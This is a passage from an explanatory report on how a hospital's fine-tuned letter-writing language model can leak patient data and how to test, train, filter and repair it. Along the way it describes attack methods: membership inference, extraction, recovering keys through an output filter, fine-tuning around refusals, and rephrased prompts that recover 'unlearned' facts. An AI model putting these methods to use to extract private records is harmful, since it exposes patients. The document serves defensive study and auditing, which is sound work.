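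A different rule compares the model with one trained without the person's data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, describes such a comparison in its draft guidelines on anonymisation, according to Brännvall and colleagues. Differential privacy mathematically limits the difference that the person's data can make. The comparison can also reveal harm that involves no attacker. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 models trained on a patient's earlier records with 100 trained without them. When patients returned with a new illness and their earlier records had affected the prediction, the models trained on those records were more likely to miss the illness.

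In the same experiment, the result depended heavily on the type of model. On emergency records, the predictions of random forests, a common type, changed significantly for 2.25% of later visits, compared with 0.04% for logistic regression. When the researchers grouped the models at random as a control, they found no significant changes.

This comparison can miss information that several people's records share. If a mother's letter and her baby's letter both describe her HIV treatment, a model trained without her letter can still reveal it. Brännvall and colleagues imagine a company that finds no significant leakage before release and then receives an erasure request from one person. A result pooled over many records is weak evidence about that person, and nobody can repeat the comparison once the company has deleted the training data.

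A third approach compares an attack's results with what the attacker could work out anyway. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) proposes using what someone could infer about a person who isn't in the data as the baseline, and argues that EU data-protection law supports this. The comparison avoids counting inferences from ordinary medical knowledge as leaks. Public information is a poor baseline, though, when a model brings together scattered facts about someone or repeats a page that its owner has since deleted.

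The hospital could use all three. It could set a fixed limit on word-for-word extraction, compare models trained with and without a patient's letters to test for inferred diagnoses, and use the public baseline to explain leaks from the base model. It should write down the limits before the tests start, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a limit that the results already meet.

### What the report must contain

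The summary should describe the risk from each attacker in the threat analysis, in words that a manager can act on. For the curious colleague, it might read: "Testers made six attempts to extract each of 500 randomly chosen letters, using details that a colleague could know. They extracted none. With 95% confidence, the same method would extract fewer than 240 of the 40,000 letters. The testers did not make thousands of attempts on any one letter."

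Another tester needs much more detail to repeat the work:

| Item | What the hospital's testers would record |
|---|---|
| Target and access | Model version, system prompt, filters and sampling settings; whether they used the chat window, the test server or the weights |
| Records | How they chose the members and non-members, which overlapping letters they dropped, whether they counted letters or patients, and how a blind baseline scored |
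| Attacks | Name, code version, settings, shadow models, and the rule for counting a match |
| Budget | Requests per letter, number of accounts, computing time, and what the attacker knew beforehand |
| Results | Counts as well as percentages, with intervals; separate figures for rare diseases and other exposed groups |
| Checks on the test | False positives, the canaries found and missed, and the detection limit |
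| Failures | Attacks that didn't work, crashed runs, and tests that the team had no time for |
| Residual risk | Which attackers the tests didn't cover, what remains plausible, and who accepted it |

Testers should report failed attacks, because readers can't otherwise tell whether an attack found nothing or never ran properly. They should also report different kinds of evidence separately. A differential-privacy guarantee holds against any attacker if the developer implemented it correctly, whereas an attack result applies only to what the testers tried. Training documentation can support a judgement but does not measure leakage.

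### When to test again

After retraining on new letters, the hospital has to repeat every test, because the weights have changed. It also has to run a full test after removing the most exposed letters. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) describes a way to find such records with little computation, but reports that deleting them often exposes others that were safe before. Moving to a larger base model needs particular care, given what Knolle and colleagues found about model size in medical imaging.

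A new interface usually requires less work. When patients get accounts, the testers have to repeat the chat-window tests with the knowledge and number of requests available to patients, but their calculations from the weights remain valid. If a software update made the chat window return probabilities, every user could perform membership inference.

New attacks can change the risk from a model even when the model stays the same. LiRA works best with dozens of shadow models, while a newer method, the Robust Membership Inference Attack, needs only one or two. In a medical privacy study, Knolle and colleagues used it on two published chest X-ray models with a single ready-made comparison model and no graphics card. The AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65, although differences between the hospitals that supplied the images may explain part of the attack's measured success. If an analysis considered an insurer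 unlikely to attack because of the cost of training shadow models, that risk would need a new rating.

The information available to attackers changes too. If a newspaper reports on a patient's rare illness, a previously anonymous letter may now identify the patient. The hospital should therefore review the threat analysis on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year, even if the engineers have changed nothing.

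## Reducing what a model memorises

If the tests show that the letter assistant leaks too much, the hospital can retrain it so that the weights hold less about each patient. To do this, a developer can choose and clean the data, then change the training process. Most of these measures only reduce the leakage that tests find, whereas differential privacy guarantees a limit on leakage but usually reduces quality more.

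### Leaving data out

A model cannot memorise text it never trained on. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) says that bank passwords and medical records should never be in training data. The hospital cannot follow that rule and still have a letter assistant, but it could leave out psychiatric letters, or the parts of ward notes that doctors never use in a letter.

Removing only the letters that a membership test found most exposed achieves less than it should, because other letters then become exposed. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) removed the training examples that were easiest to attack and retrained the model. Privacy should have improved 15-fold but improved only twofold, and neither the smaller dataset nor statistical noise explained the difference.

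Text models behave similarly. In *What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?* (2023), a fine-tuned GPT-2 leaked 44 email addresses. The researchers deleted them from the dataset and fine-tuned again, and the new model leaked 20 addresses that the first had not. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that adding personal details to the training data raised the risk of extraction for those already there. It is therefore safer to leave out whole categories of letters and to test again afterwards.

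### Removing duplicates

Removing repeated text from the training data requires fewer resources than any other measure. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. They then compared two models of 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on a 750-gigabyte web collection and the other on the same collection after software had deleted exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples from each, the first model reproduced 1,427,212 distinct training passages of 400 characters and the second reproduced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. Removing the repeats does not make the model worse at predicting text, and it shortens training.

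Many developers remove only identical documents, which is not enough. The web collections that Kandpal and colleagues examined had already been through that step and still contained millions of passages that each appeared at least ten times.

Some leakage remains after a thorough clean-up. When the cleaned model reproduced training text, an attacker with a second model for comparison could distinguish it from invented text almost as well as before the clean-up (AUC 0.87, compared with 0.88). The experiment also counted only text generated without a prompt, so it doesn't show how well the clean-up protects against a colleague who already knows the start of a letter and uses it as a prompt.

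Medical histories copied between letters are the harder problem for the hospital. Doctors usually change a dose or a date, so removing exact repeats deletes only the passages they left unchanged. The engineers could group the letters by patient and keep only the latest version of each history.

### Removing names and identifiers

Scrubbing means using software to find personal details in the text and replace them with a blank or a label. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, measured its effect by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They compared scrubbing with differentially private training, described below, and with the two combined. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

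| Measure | No protection | Differential privacy, ε = 8 | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Personal details extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Right detail picked from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| AUC of membership inference | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The 0% for scrubbing is partly circular because Lukas and colleagues used the same software to scrub the text and to look for leaks. A name the software missed in the training data could also go uncounted in the output. They cite a tool that found 97% of the names in clinical notes but only 80% of the care-unit numbers, and they knew of no public tool that recognised descriptions of a person's appearance. Details that look harmless can also identify people when combined, as sex, date of birth and postcode do for between 63% and 87% of people in the United States.

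The last row matters more to the hospital. Scrubbing lowered the AUC only from 0.96 to 0.82, because the model still memorises the rest of the letter. An insurer with an old copy of a letter could remove the names and run the test.

Scrubbing also made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Some developers therefore replace each name with a consistent pseudonym, which lets the model learn that two sentences concern the same person. But anyone who works out who the pseudonym stands for can then connect everything written about that person.

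### Skipping tokens during training

A developer can also change the training objective. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduces the goldfish loss, which excludes one in every $k$ tokens from the loss calculation. The model reads the skipped tokens as context but never trains on predicting them, so it has to guess them to reproduce a passage. The choice of tokens depends on the text just before them, so the loss skips the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage, and the model doesn't train on predicting them even when the passage is repeated.

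Suppose the model gives a memorised token a probability $p$ and a skipped token a probability $q$. The chance that it reproduces $n$ tokens correctly is then about

$$p^{\,n(1-1/k)}\; q^{\,n/k}.$$

With $p$ = 99.9%, $q$ = 95% and one token in three skipped, the chance of reproducing 16 tokens is 75%, compared with 98% under ordinary training. For 256 tokens, it is about 1%, compared with 77%.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested the goldfish loss on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, skipping 2% of the tokens. The researchers gave each model 50 tokens of a book and compared its next 500 with the original, using a score from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). After 128 exposures to a text, the largest ordinary model scored above 0.95 on most passages. The models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4 and did as well as the ordinary models on general benchmarks. The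 open language-model project *Apertus* (2025) adopted the method, partly because removing text from a finished model requires knowing which text to remove.

The goldfish loss gives no formal guarantee, and it protects long passages much better than short facts. With 2% of tokens skipped, there is a 92% chance that training skips none of the tokens in a four-token diagnosis. Near-duplicates also weaken the protection. A doctor's small edit to one copy can change which of the following tokens are skipped, so the model may learn from one copy what it missed in the other.

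### Smaller models and shorter training

Larger models memorise more, but the difference depends on the data. Lukas and colleagues extracted 9% of the personal details in the court cases from GPT-2 Small and 23% from GPT-2 Large, which has six times as many parameters. On company emails, the figures were 6% and 7%. A smaller model usually also writes worse letters, so the hospital should measure both memorisation and letter quality before switching.

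Shortening training is easier. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled the amount of training text a model reproduced. Extra passes can have a larger effect on models fine-tuned on small datasets, as the Llama experiment with 1,000 passages showed.

Many developers already stop training when the loss on held-out text stops falling, but that is too late to protect privacy. Lukas and colleagues followed this rule with their unprotected models and could still extract 23% of the personal details. The hospital could instead choose the earliest saved copy of the model that writes letters the doctors find acceptable.

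### How differentially private training works

The usual method of differentially private training is DP-SGD, which modifies the ordinary training step:

1. Draw a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of being in it.
2. Calculate separately each example's gradient (the change in the weights that it calls for).
3. Clip it. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$.
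4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to $C$, and update the weights.
5. Record how much privacy the step used, and stop when the total reaches the budget.

In the notation of the ordinary training step, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\eta}{m}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j \min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_j\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

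where $g_j$ is the gradient of example $j$, $\lVert g_j\rVert$ is its length and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Suppose $C$ is 1. A cataract letter with a gradient of length 0.8 passes unchanged, while a rare-disease letter with a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size. The noise then hides whether the letter was in the batch at all.

The amount of noise doesn't depend on batch size, so a large batch dilutes it. This is why the method needs a lot of data. Lukas and colleagues tried it on 1,268 court cases and could not get both a reasonable ε and a usable model. The hospital's 40,000 letters are a better starting point, but only a trial can show whether they are enough.

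### What the guarantee means

A training method is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $O$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O] + \delta.$$

$M(D)$ is the model produced by training on $D$. A small ε means the result would have been almost as likely without the record. The number δ is a small allowance for cases where this limit fails.

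The definition limits every membership attack. Let $O$ be all the models that would lead an attacker to conclude that a letter was in the training data. If it was, the probability of getting such a model is the attack's true-positive rate, and if it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot \text{FPR} + \delta.$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε = 1 allows an attacker to identify at most about 0.27% of members, and ε = 2 allows about 0.74%. At ε = 8, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is almost 3,000, and the definition would permit an attack that identifies 99.9% of members.

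Yet differential privacy at ε = 8 completely stopped the membership attack of Lukas and colleagues and cut extraction from 23% to 3%. The formula and the experiment can both be right, because the formula covers the worst possible record and attacker, while the experiment covers one attack on ordinary records. An organisation that relies on ε = 8 is therefore relying mostly on the experiment. Training with differential privacy on scrubbed text also removed the remaining membership leak and left the perplexity at 16.

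According to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), later computation on the private model cannot weaken the guarantee as long as it does not use the training data again. Privacy losses from training on the same data also add up. If the hospital trains one model on its letters at ε = 2 and another on the same letters next year at ε = 2, the total ε for each letter can reach 4.

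### VaultGemma and the loss of quality

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model with 1 billion parameters. At its release, it was the largest openly published model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google trained it with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences on average, spread over 2,048 chips. The table gives benchmark scores for VaultGemma, a similar Google model trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2 (2019).

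| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

According to Google, private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. In return, the usual test with 50-token openings found no exact or near-exact memorised text in about a million training samples, while every ordinary Gemma model had some. By the rule of three, the rate is therefore at most about three in a million, with 95% confidence, for samples chosen and attacked in the same way.

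Google's guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. Adding up ε over seven copies gives 14, which is effectively no formal limit. The memorisation test is better evidence about those documents than the guarantee.

Most organisations will apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a model that was pre-trained without it. This protects the fine-tuning data but not the pre-training data that the base model memorised. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security.

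### Factual errors in privately trained models

Private training can also make a model less accurate in a way that the usual quality measure misses. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and asked it to write articles on topics they covered. Another model then checked each claim against the original article. On AI topics too recent to be in the model's pre-training data, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. On science topics, the loss was smaller, from 56.1% to 53.5%.

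Human readers saw the same decline. In the better articles, they found support in the source for 54% of the claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 32% after private fine-tuning with ε = 16. Even so, the privately trained models often had lower perplexity on the science topics, so a hospital that checks only perplexity would miss the decline.

Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it, and that under strict privacy budgets even frequent repetition didn't help. The method is meant to keep a model from learning one patient's diagnosis, but it can also keep the model from learning the right dose of a new drug that appears in three letters, and the model may then write a wrong one.

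Better use of public data can recover some of the quality lost in private training. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses part of the privacy budget to find which public texts most resemble the private data, then pre-trains on a mixture weighted towards them. In one test at ε = 1, this lowered perplexity by about 13% compared with an equal mixture. The test used a model with 355 million parameters and fine-tuned only its last layers, so it is unclear how much a model the size of the hospital's would gain.

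### How a guarantee can mislead

A supplier may offer the hospital a "differentially private" product. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* gives advice on judging such claims. Near and Darais (2023) wrote the draft, and Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote the final version, published that March. NIST described the changes as making the wording more precise.

Near and Darais report a consensus that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real deployments use values up to 20, and experiments have shown that values at the upper end of that range do not always protect people.

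In many ways, the unit of privacy matters more than ε. If a hospital uses one letter as the unit and sets ε to 2, a patient with three letters has a combined ε of about 6. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker could then identify up to 40% of such patients, compared with 0.74% if their combined ε were 2. The safest default is to use one person as the unit, usually by capping how many records each person contributes.

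Choosing the unit that differential privacy should protect can be hard for text, because a letter may concern several people. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) also calls this choice difficult. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* avoided the problem in its email experiment by dropping received and forwarded messages. Lukas and colleagues give the example of several people writing that "Jane Doe was diagnosed with cancer". Differential privacy can hide who wrote the sentence while the model still reveals the diagnosis, so removing duplicates and names remains necessary.

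A low ε can also result from choosing a large δ. In an example from Near and Darais, the same guarantee has ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰. Software that publishes one randomly chosen person's full record can satisfy the definition of differential privacy if δ is greater than one divided by the number of people. For the hospital's 30,000 patients, that threshold is about 0.00003, so δ should be far smaller.

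The guarantee covers only the model produced by private training. If the hospital keeps using an older model that was trained on the same letters without this protection, or if someone copies the folder of letters, the patients are as exposed as before.

### Auditing the guarantee

A programming mistake can destroy the protection without any visible sign. *UniAud* (2025) points out that random batches, clipping and noise must all work correctly, and Near and Darais advise using well-tested libraries instead of writing new code. An audit looks for such mistakes by attacking the model and calculating how large ε must be for the attack to have worked as well as it did. Rearranging the limit on membership attacks gives

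$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

In the hospital's hypothetical membership test, the attack flagged 6% of members and 0.5% of non-members. With δ = 0, that gives ε ≥ ln 12, or about 2.5. Allowing for sampling error, the true rates could be 4.6% and 1.2%, which would lower the bound to about 1.3. A supplier who had promised ε = 1 would still have to explain why the bound exceeded it. The audit would neither contradict nor confirm a promise of ε = 8, because a stronger attack might find more leakage. The hospital's own model used ordinary training, so the 2.5 measures the leakage this attack found but doesn't set an upper limit on it.

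In the original audits, researchers trained the model hundreds of times, with a canary in half of the runs, and counted how often the attack correctly guessed whether the canary was present. Even if the attack makes no mistakes in 500 runs with the canary and 500 without, the audit can only show that ε is at least about 5.1 because of sampling error.

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), by Steinke and others, needs only one run:

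1. Create many canaries, say 1,000, and toss a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score every canary, for example by its loss.
4. Guess that the highest-scoring ones were in and the lowest-scoring ones were out, and make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses.

If δ is 0, each guess is right with a probability of at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. Suppose the auditors make 100 guesses and get 90 right. That suggests a lower bound on ε of ln 9, or about 2.2, which falls to about 1.6 after allowing for sampling error. According to *UniAud*, one-run audits detect less, especially as the number of canaries grows. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) notes that they also cannot use LiRA, which depends on shadow models.

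The result of a privacy audit also depends on the auditor's access. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) distinguishes black-box auditors, who can only insert examples and inspect the final model, from auditors who can insert specially designed gradients at every training step. A low ε from a black-box audit is therefore weaker reassurance than a low ε from an audit with gradient access.

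The audit of a language model depends heavily on the choice of canary. According to *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), Panda and others (2025) made one from two tokens that each occur exactly once in the fine-tuning data and never next to each other. Nothing else in the data teaches the model that the second token follows the first, so if fine-tuning makes the model more likely to predict that sequence, the canary is probably the cause. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) used a similar idea to audit Google's Gemma 2, with tokens that did not occur in the fine-tuning data.

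The hospital's existing model has no canaries. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes a method for finished models that compares records known to be in the training data with records known not to be, and corrects for other differences between the two groups. The paper likens this method to an observational study and canary audits to a randomised trial. The result depends on how well the correction works, so the method does not replace canaries at the next fine-tuning.

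## Limiting what a deployed system gives away, and repairing leaks

The hospital can also put controls around the finished letter assistant to limit what users can ask and what they get back. Most take days to install, whereas retraining takes weeks. The controls don't remove anything from the weights, so they don't stop a thief who runs a stolen copy without them.

### Withholding probabilities

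Many attacks rely on the model's probabilities, so an operator can hide or distort them. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) tested how much this protects a classifier. One defence, MemGuard, distorts the probabilities without changing the model's answer. On a network trained on 10,000 Texas hospital records, it cut the accuracy of a membership attack that used the probabilities from 84.0% to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. An attack that used only the answers was right 80.3% of the time with or without the defence.

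The label-only attack sends many slightly altered copies of a record, for example with a few yes-or-no entries flipped, and counts how often the model still answers correctly. A model's answers tend to be more stable for records it trained on, so the count can replace the hidden score. An attacker can even skip the altered copies and guess that every record the model gets wrong was not in the training data. The accuracy of that attack is

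$$\frac12+\frac{\text{training accuracy}-\text{test accuracy}}{2}.$$

It reached 73.9% on the Texas network, so that network must have been about 48 percentage points more accurate on its training records than on new ones. That is severe overfitting, and the attacks would probably do worse on a better-trained model.

Label-only attacks are also slow. The one on the Texas network used 10,000 queries per record, which would take 50 days at 200 a day. On photographs, about 2,500 queries were enough to match the best attack that used scores. *OSLO* (2024) proposes a label-only attack that needs only one query, and reports that earlier ones found few members at low false-positive rates.

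Withholding probabilities still helps because it forces attackers to use slower methods, but it is weak protection on its own. In experiments by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, only differentially private training and a strong penalty on large weights consistently reduced the leak, and both made the model less accurate. The hospital's chat window already returns only text, so only the test server still needs to be restricted.

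### Filters that block training text

An output filter compares the model's text with the training data and blocks matches. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a strict one. If the model's next token would complete a ten-token sequence on a list taken from the training data, the filter makes the model use a different token. The list is stored as a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally flags one that isn't there. For an 800-gigabyte training set it took up 1.6 gigabytes, because it left out sequences that were not repeated. The hospital would have to include those, since most of its patients have only one letter, but its 20 million tokens would need only about 25 megabytes.

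The filter made the output of GPT-Neo models much less similar to the training text, especially for passages with many copies, and did not reduce the models' general performance. Near copies still got through. A model might change one token in ten, or alter the spelling, punctuation or spacing. When the researchers counted near copies as well as exact ones in unfiltered output, they found up to twice as many memorised passages. A filter for exact matches could therefore miss up to half of them, although the researchers warn that their similarity threshold is rough.

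They found the same weakness in GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant with an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. Small changes to the style of a request made Copilot produce memorised code in the changed style. Copies also got past the filter in ordinary use when the model made small errors.

In a hospital, a filter that forces the model to choose another token could change a correct dose to a wrong one, so it is safer to discard the whole draft and generate a new one. The filter also has to allow text that matches the current patient's own earlier letters, because doctors have good reason to repeat that patient's history.

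### Filters that reveal training data

A filter that blocks training text can itself leak information, because a blocked passage must have been on its list. A language model will usually repeat a text that appears several times in its input, so if it fails to do so with the filter on, the text was almost certainly in the training data, and if it succeeds, the text was not. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) used this method to work out that GitHub had last collected Copilot's training data around October 2021.

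They then simulated a filter for GPT-Neo whose list included 1,000 private cryptographic keys. Starting from the opening line that all such keys share, they tested possible next tokens one at a time and recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries for each. The model had never trained on those keys, so the leak came only from the filter.

At 200 requests a day, one account would need more than four and a half years to make 340,000 queries. Confirming that a known letter was in the training data takes far fewer queries, so an insurer with an old letter and a borrowed account could probably do it in an afternoon. The hospital rated extracting a diagnosis as severe and proving that someone was a patient as moderate, so a filter is probably worth having. A psychiatric clinic, where both are severe, might do better without one. The hospital must protect the filter file as carefully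 as the letters, because anyone who copies it can check phrases against it directly.

A differential-privacy guarantee for the model does not cover the filter, and it may not cover the cleaning of the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues added 256 near-duplicates of one photograph to a dataset and then removed duplicates automatically. Whether this step deleted the added pictures depended on whether the original photograph was in the dataset, so one person's record affected hundreds of others. Training with a nominal ε of 1 then gave a true ε of at least 7.5. The attacker must be able to add records to the training data, but a supplier who promises a value of ε should still say whether it covers the whole process, from the raw data to the filter.

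### Training the model to refuse

Developers also train chatbots to decline requests for private or copyrighted text. This reduces accidental leaks and discourages casual attempts, but the memorised text stays in the weights. Nasr and colleagues recovered it with a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning, so a supplier that sells fine-tuning also gives users a way around its refusals. Liu and colleagues conclude that stronger refusal training and better output filters may not solve the problem as long as books remain in the pre-training data and users can fine-tune the model.

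Refusals work poorly for the letter assistant because it has to write about illnesses. The engineers could train it to decline questions about anyone except the patient whose notes are open. But an attacker can present a neighbour's age, ward and complaint as a new patient's, and the model cannot tell the difference.

### Request limits, monitoring and narrower access

The formula for repeated attempts, $1-(1-p)^n$, shows how much a request limit helps. The table gives the chance that one account extracts a particular letter at least once, under the hospital's limit of 200 requests a day and under a stricter limit of 40.

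| Chance per attempt | 200 requests, one day | 200 a day for 30 days | 40 requests, one day | 40 a day for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | almost 100% | 33% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 99.8% | 4% | 70% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.6% | 0.004% | 0.1% |

If $p$ is 0.001, a limit of 200 attempts a day still gives the attacker an 18% chance of success on the first day. On average the attacker succeeds after 1,000 attempts, or five days. The limit mainly gives the hospital time to notice the attack, because 1,000 very similar requests build up in the log over those five days. A limit alone is enough only for letters that are already very hard to extract. An attacker can also spread the attempts over several accounts, which is why Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that query limits would stop their attack.

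Limits work better in combination with other measures. Suppose a filter catches nine out of ten copies, so the chance of success per attempt falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the hospital also lowers the limit to 40. The chance of success over a month then drops from 99.8% to about 11%, assuming the attacker doesn't learn how to get near copies past the filter.

Monitoring should cover replies as well as requests, since a leak can occur without anyone asking for it. The software could flag any draft that shares a long run of words with another patient's training letter, and any account that sends dozens of similar requests. Monitoring each account separately misses an attacker who uses several. Pooling requests across accounts solves that problem but can reveal what other people asked. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a published defence for image classifiers that rejects any query too similar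 to an earlier one from any user. They sent it 2,000 images, 1,000 of which had already been submitted by simulated users, and the rejections identified exactly those 1,000. If the assistant blocked requests after several people had asked about the same patient, a curious nurse would learn that colleagues had been asking too. Sending security staff a silent alert instead of blocking the request avoids this.

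Narrowing access may protect the hospital more than any of these. The hospital could replace the free-text chat window with a button in the patient's record that sends only that patient's notes. A colleague could then enter a neighbour's details only by falsifying medical notes. But staff could no longer ask the assistant to rewrite a paragraph, and patients could not ask it what their letters mean.

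### When a test or a user finds a leak

Suppose a ward doctor reports that a draft contains another patient's history. The hospital can respond in this order:

1. Contain the leak by switching the assistant off, or by replacing it with the base model, which never trained on the letters. Keep a copy of the faulty version, its settings and its logs.
2. Check whether the text came from the weights or from a document that the software had retrieved.
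3. Search the logs for earlier leaks.
4. Work out whose data the model could reveal.
5. Choose a repair: a filter, unlearning, retraining or withdrawal.
6. Test the repaired system before it goes back into use.

If 600 staff sent 20 requests a day for 90 days, the logs contain about 1.1 million replies. The software from the extraction test can search them for passages from other patients' letters, and should allow for near copies. Finding no such passages doesn't prove that nobody exploited the leak, because the logs don't record requests to a stolen copy of the weights. The result still matters for the duty to notify a breach under EU law.

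To find out whose data is affected, the testers look for every letter that contains the leaked passage or something close to it. They can then calculate the extraction probability of all 40,000 letters to see whether the leak is an isolated case. Facts that point to the leaked one also matter, because *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that a model can still reveal a seemingly erased fact if related knowledge remains. For example, deleting the words "HIV positive" does little to protect a patient if the model still reproduces the patient's list of HIV drugs.

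### What unlearning does

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data, while keeping its other abilities. The oldest method for language models runs training in reverse, changing the weights to raise the loss on the text to be forgotten. This easily damages the model's other abilities, so newer methods penalise the unwanted answers more gently, reward plausible alternatives, or disrupt the model's internal processing of the topic.

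Unlearning is attractive because it is fast. IBM's *원하지 않는 콘텐츠를 “잊도록” 대형 언어 모델을 학습시키기*, a Korean-language article on teaching models to forget unwanted content, reports that a team led by IBM researcher Nathalie Baracaldo reduced a Llama model's toxicity score from 15.4% to 4.8% without loss of accuracy. This took 224 seconds, compared with months for retraining. Baracaldo argues that developers can keep other defences, such as data filtering, and patch the model whenever they find a problem, but she says the technique is at an early stage and doesn't scale well enough. Because toxicity is a general behaviour, the result is weak evidence that unlearning can remove one patient's record.

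### The study that recovered forgotten facts

Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) announced a study of this question on 30 November. The next day, eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported that the researchers had recovered facts in "up to 84.3% of tests". The paper itself had appeared in August, and most of its authors are at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

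In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They then used four unlearning methods to make it forget two of those authors, who accounted for 40 questions. The standard score for forgetting measures how closely the model's behaviour on those questions resembles that of a model never trained on them, with 1 as the best result.

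Next, a second model wrote questions in eight styles, such as role play, multiple choice and appeals to authority, and revised those that failed. A third model compared each reply with the correct answer and scored how much the reply revealed, from 0 to 1. An attack counted as successful if the score was above 0.2.

| Unlearning method | Forgetting score | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NPO: penalises the unwanted answers | 0.919 | 72.8% |
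| SimNPO: a simpler version of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO: also rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU: scrambles internal processing | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

The headline figure of 84.3% is for the method that also scored worst on the standard test. The more important finding is that SimNPO, which scored almost perfectly on that test, was only about 13 percentage points harder to attack than a model that had unlearned nothing.

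However, the percentages probably overstate how much the models remembered. When one researcher checked ten replies by hand, the automatic verdict was right for only seven. One reply gave the wrong occupations for both of an author's parents and still scored 0.739. The study also gives no attack rate for a model that never trained on the two authors. Such a model could guess some answers, such as the birthplace of a man called Al-Kuwaiti. NPO would have removed about 17% of what the attack could recover if that model had scored 0%, and 84% if it had scored 70%.

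Even so, some of the facts that were meant to be removed were clearly still in the weights, because the models output details that nobody could guess. One unlearned model gave the name of the French literary prize that the same invented author had won, and another reproduced a long sentence about an author's parents word for word. How often this happens with real people's data or larger models remains unknown.

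Gupta and colleagues also asked the models the questions in seven other languages without any tricks, and only 33 of 1,116 replies leaked by a different measure. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested another unlearning method on similar invented facts and found that changing the language could change whether the method appeared to have worked.

### Forgotten or hidden

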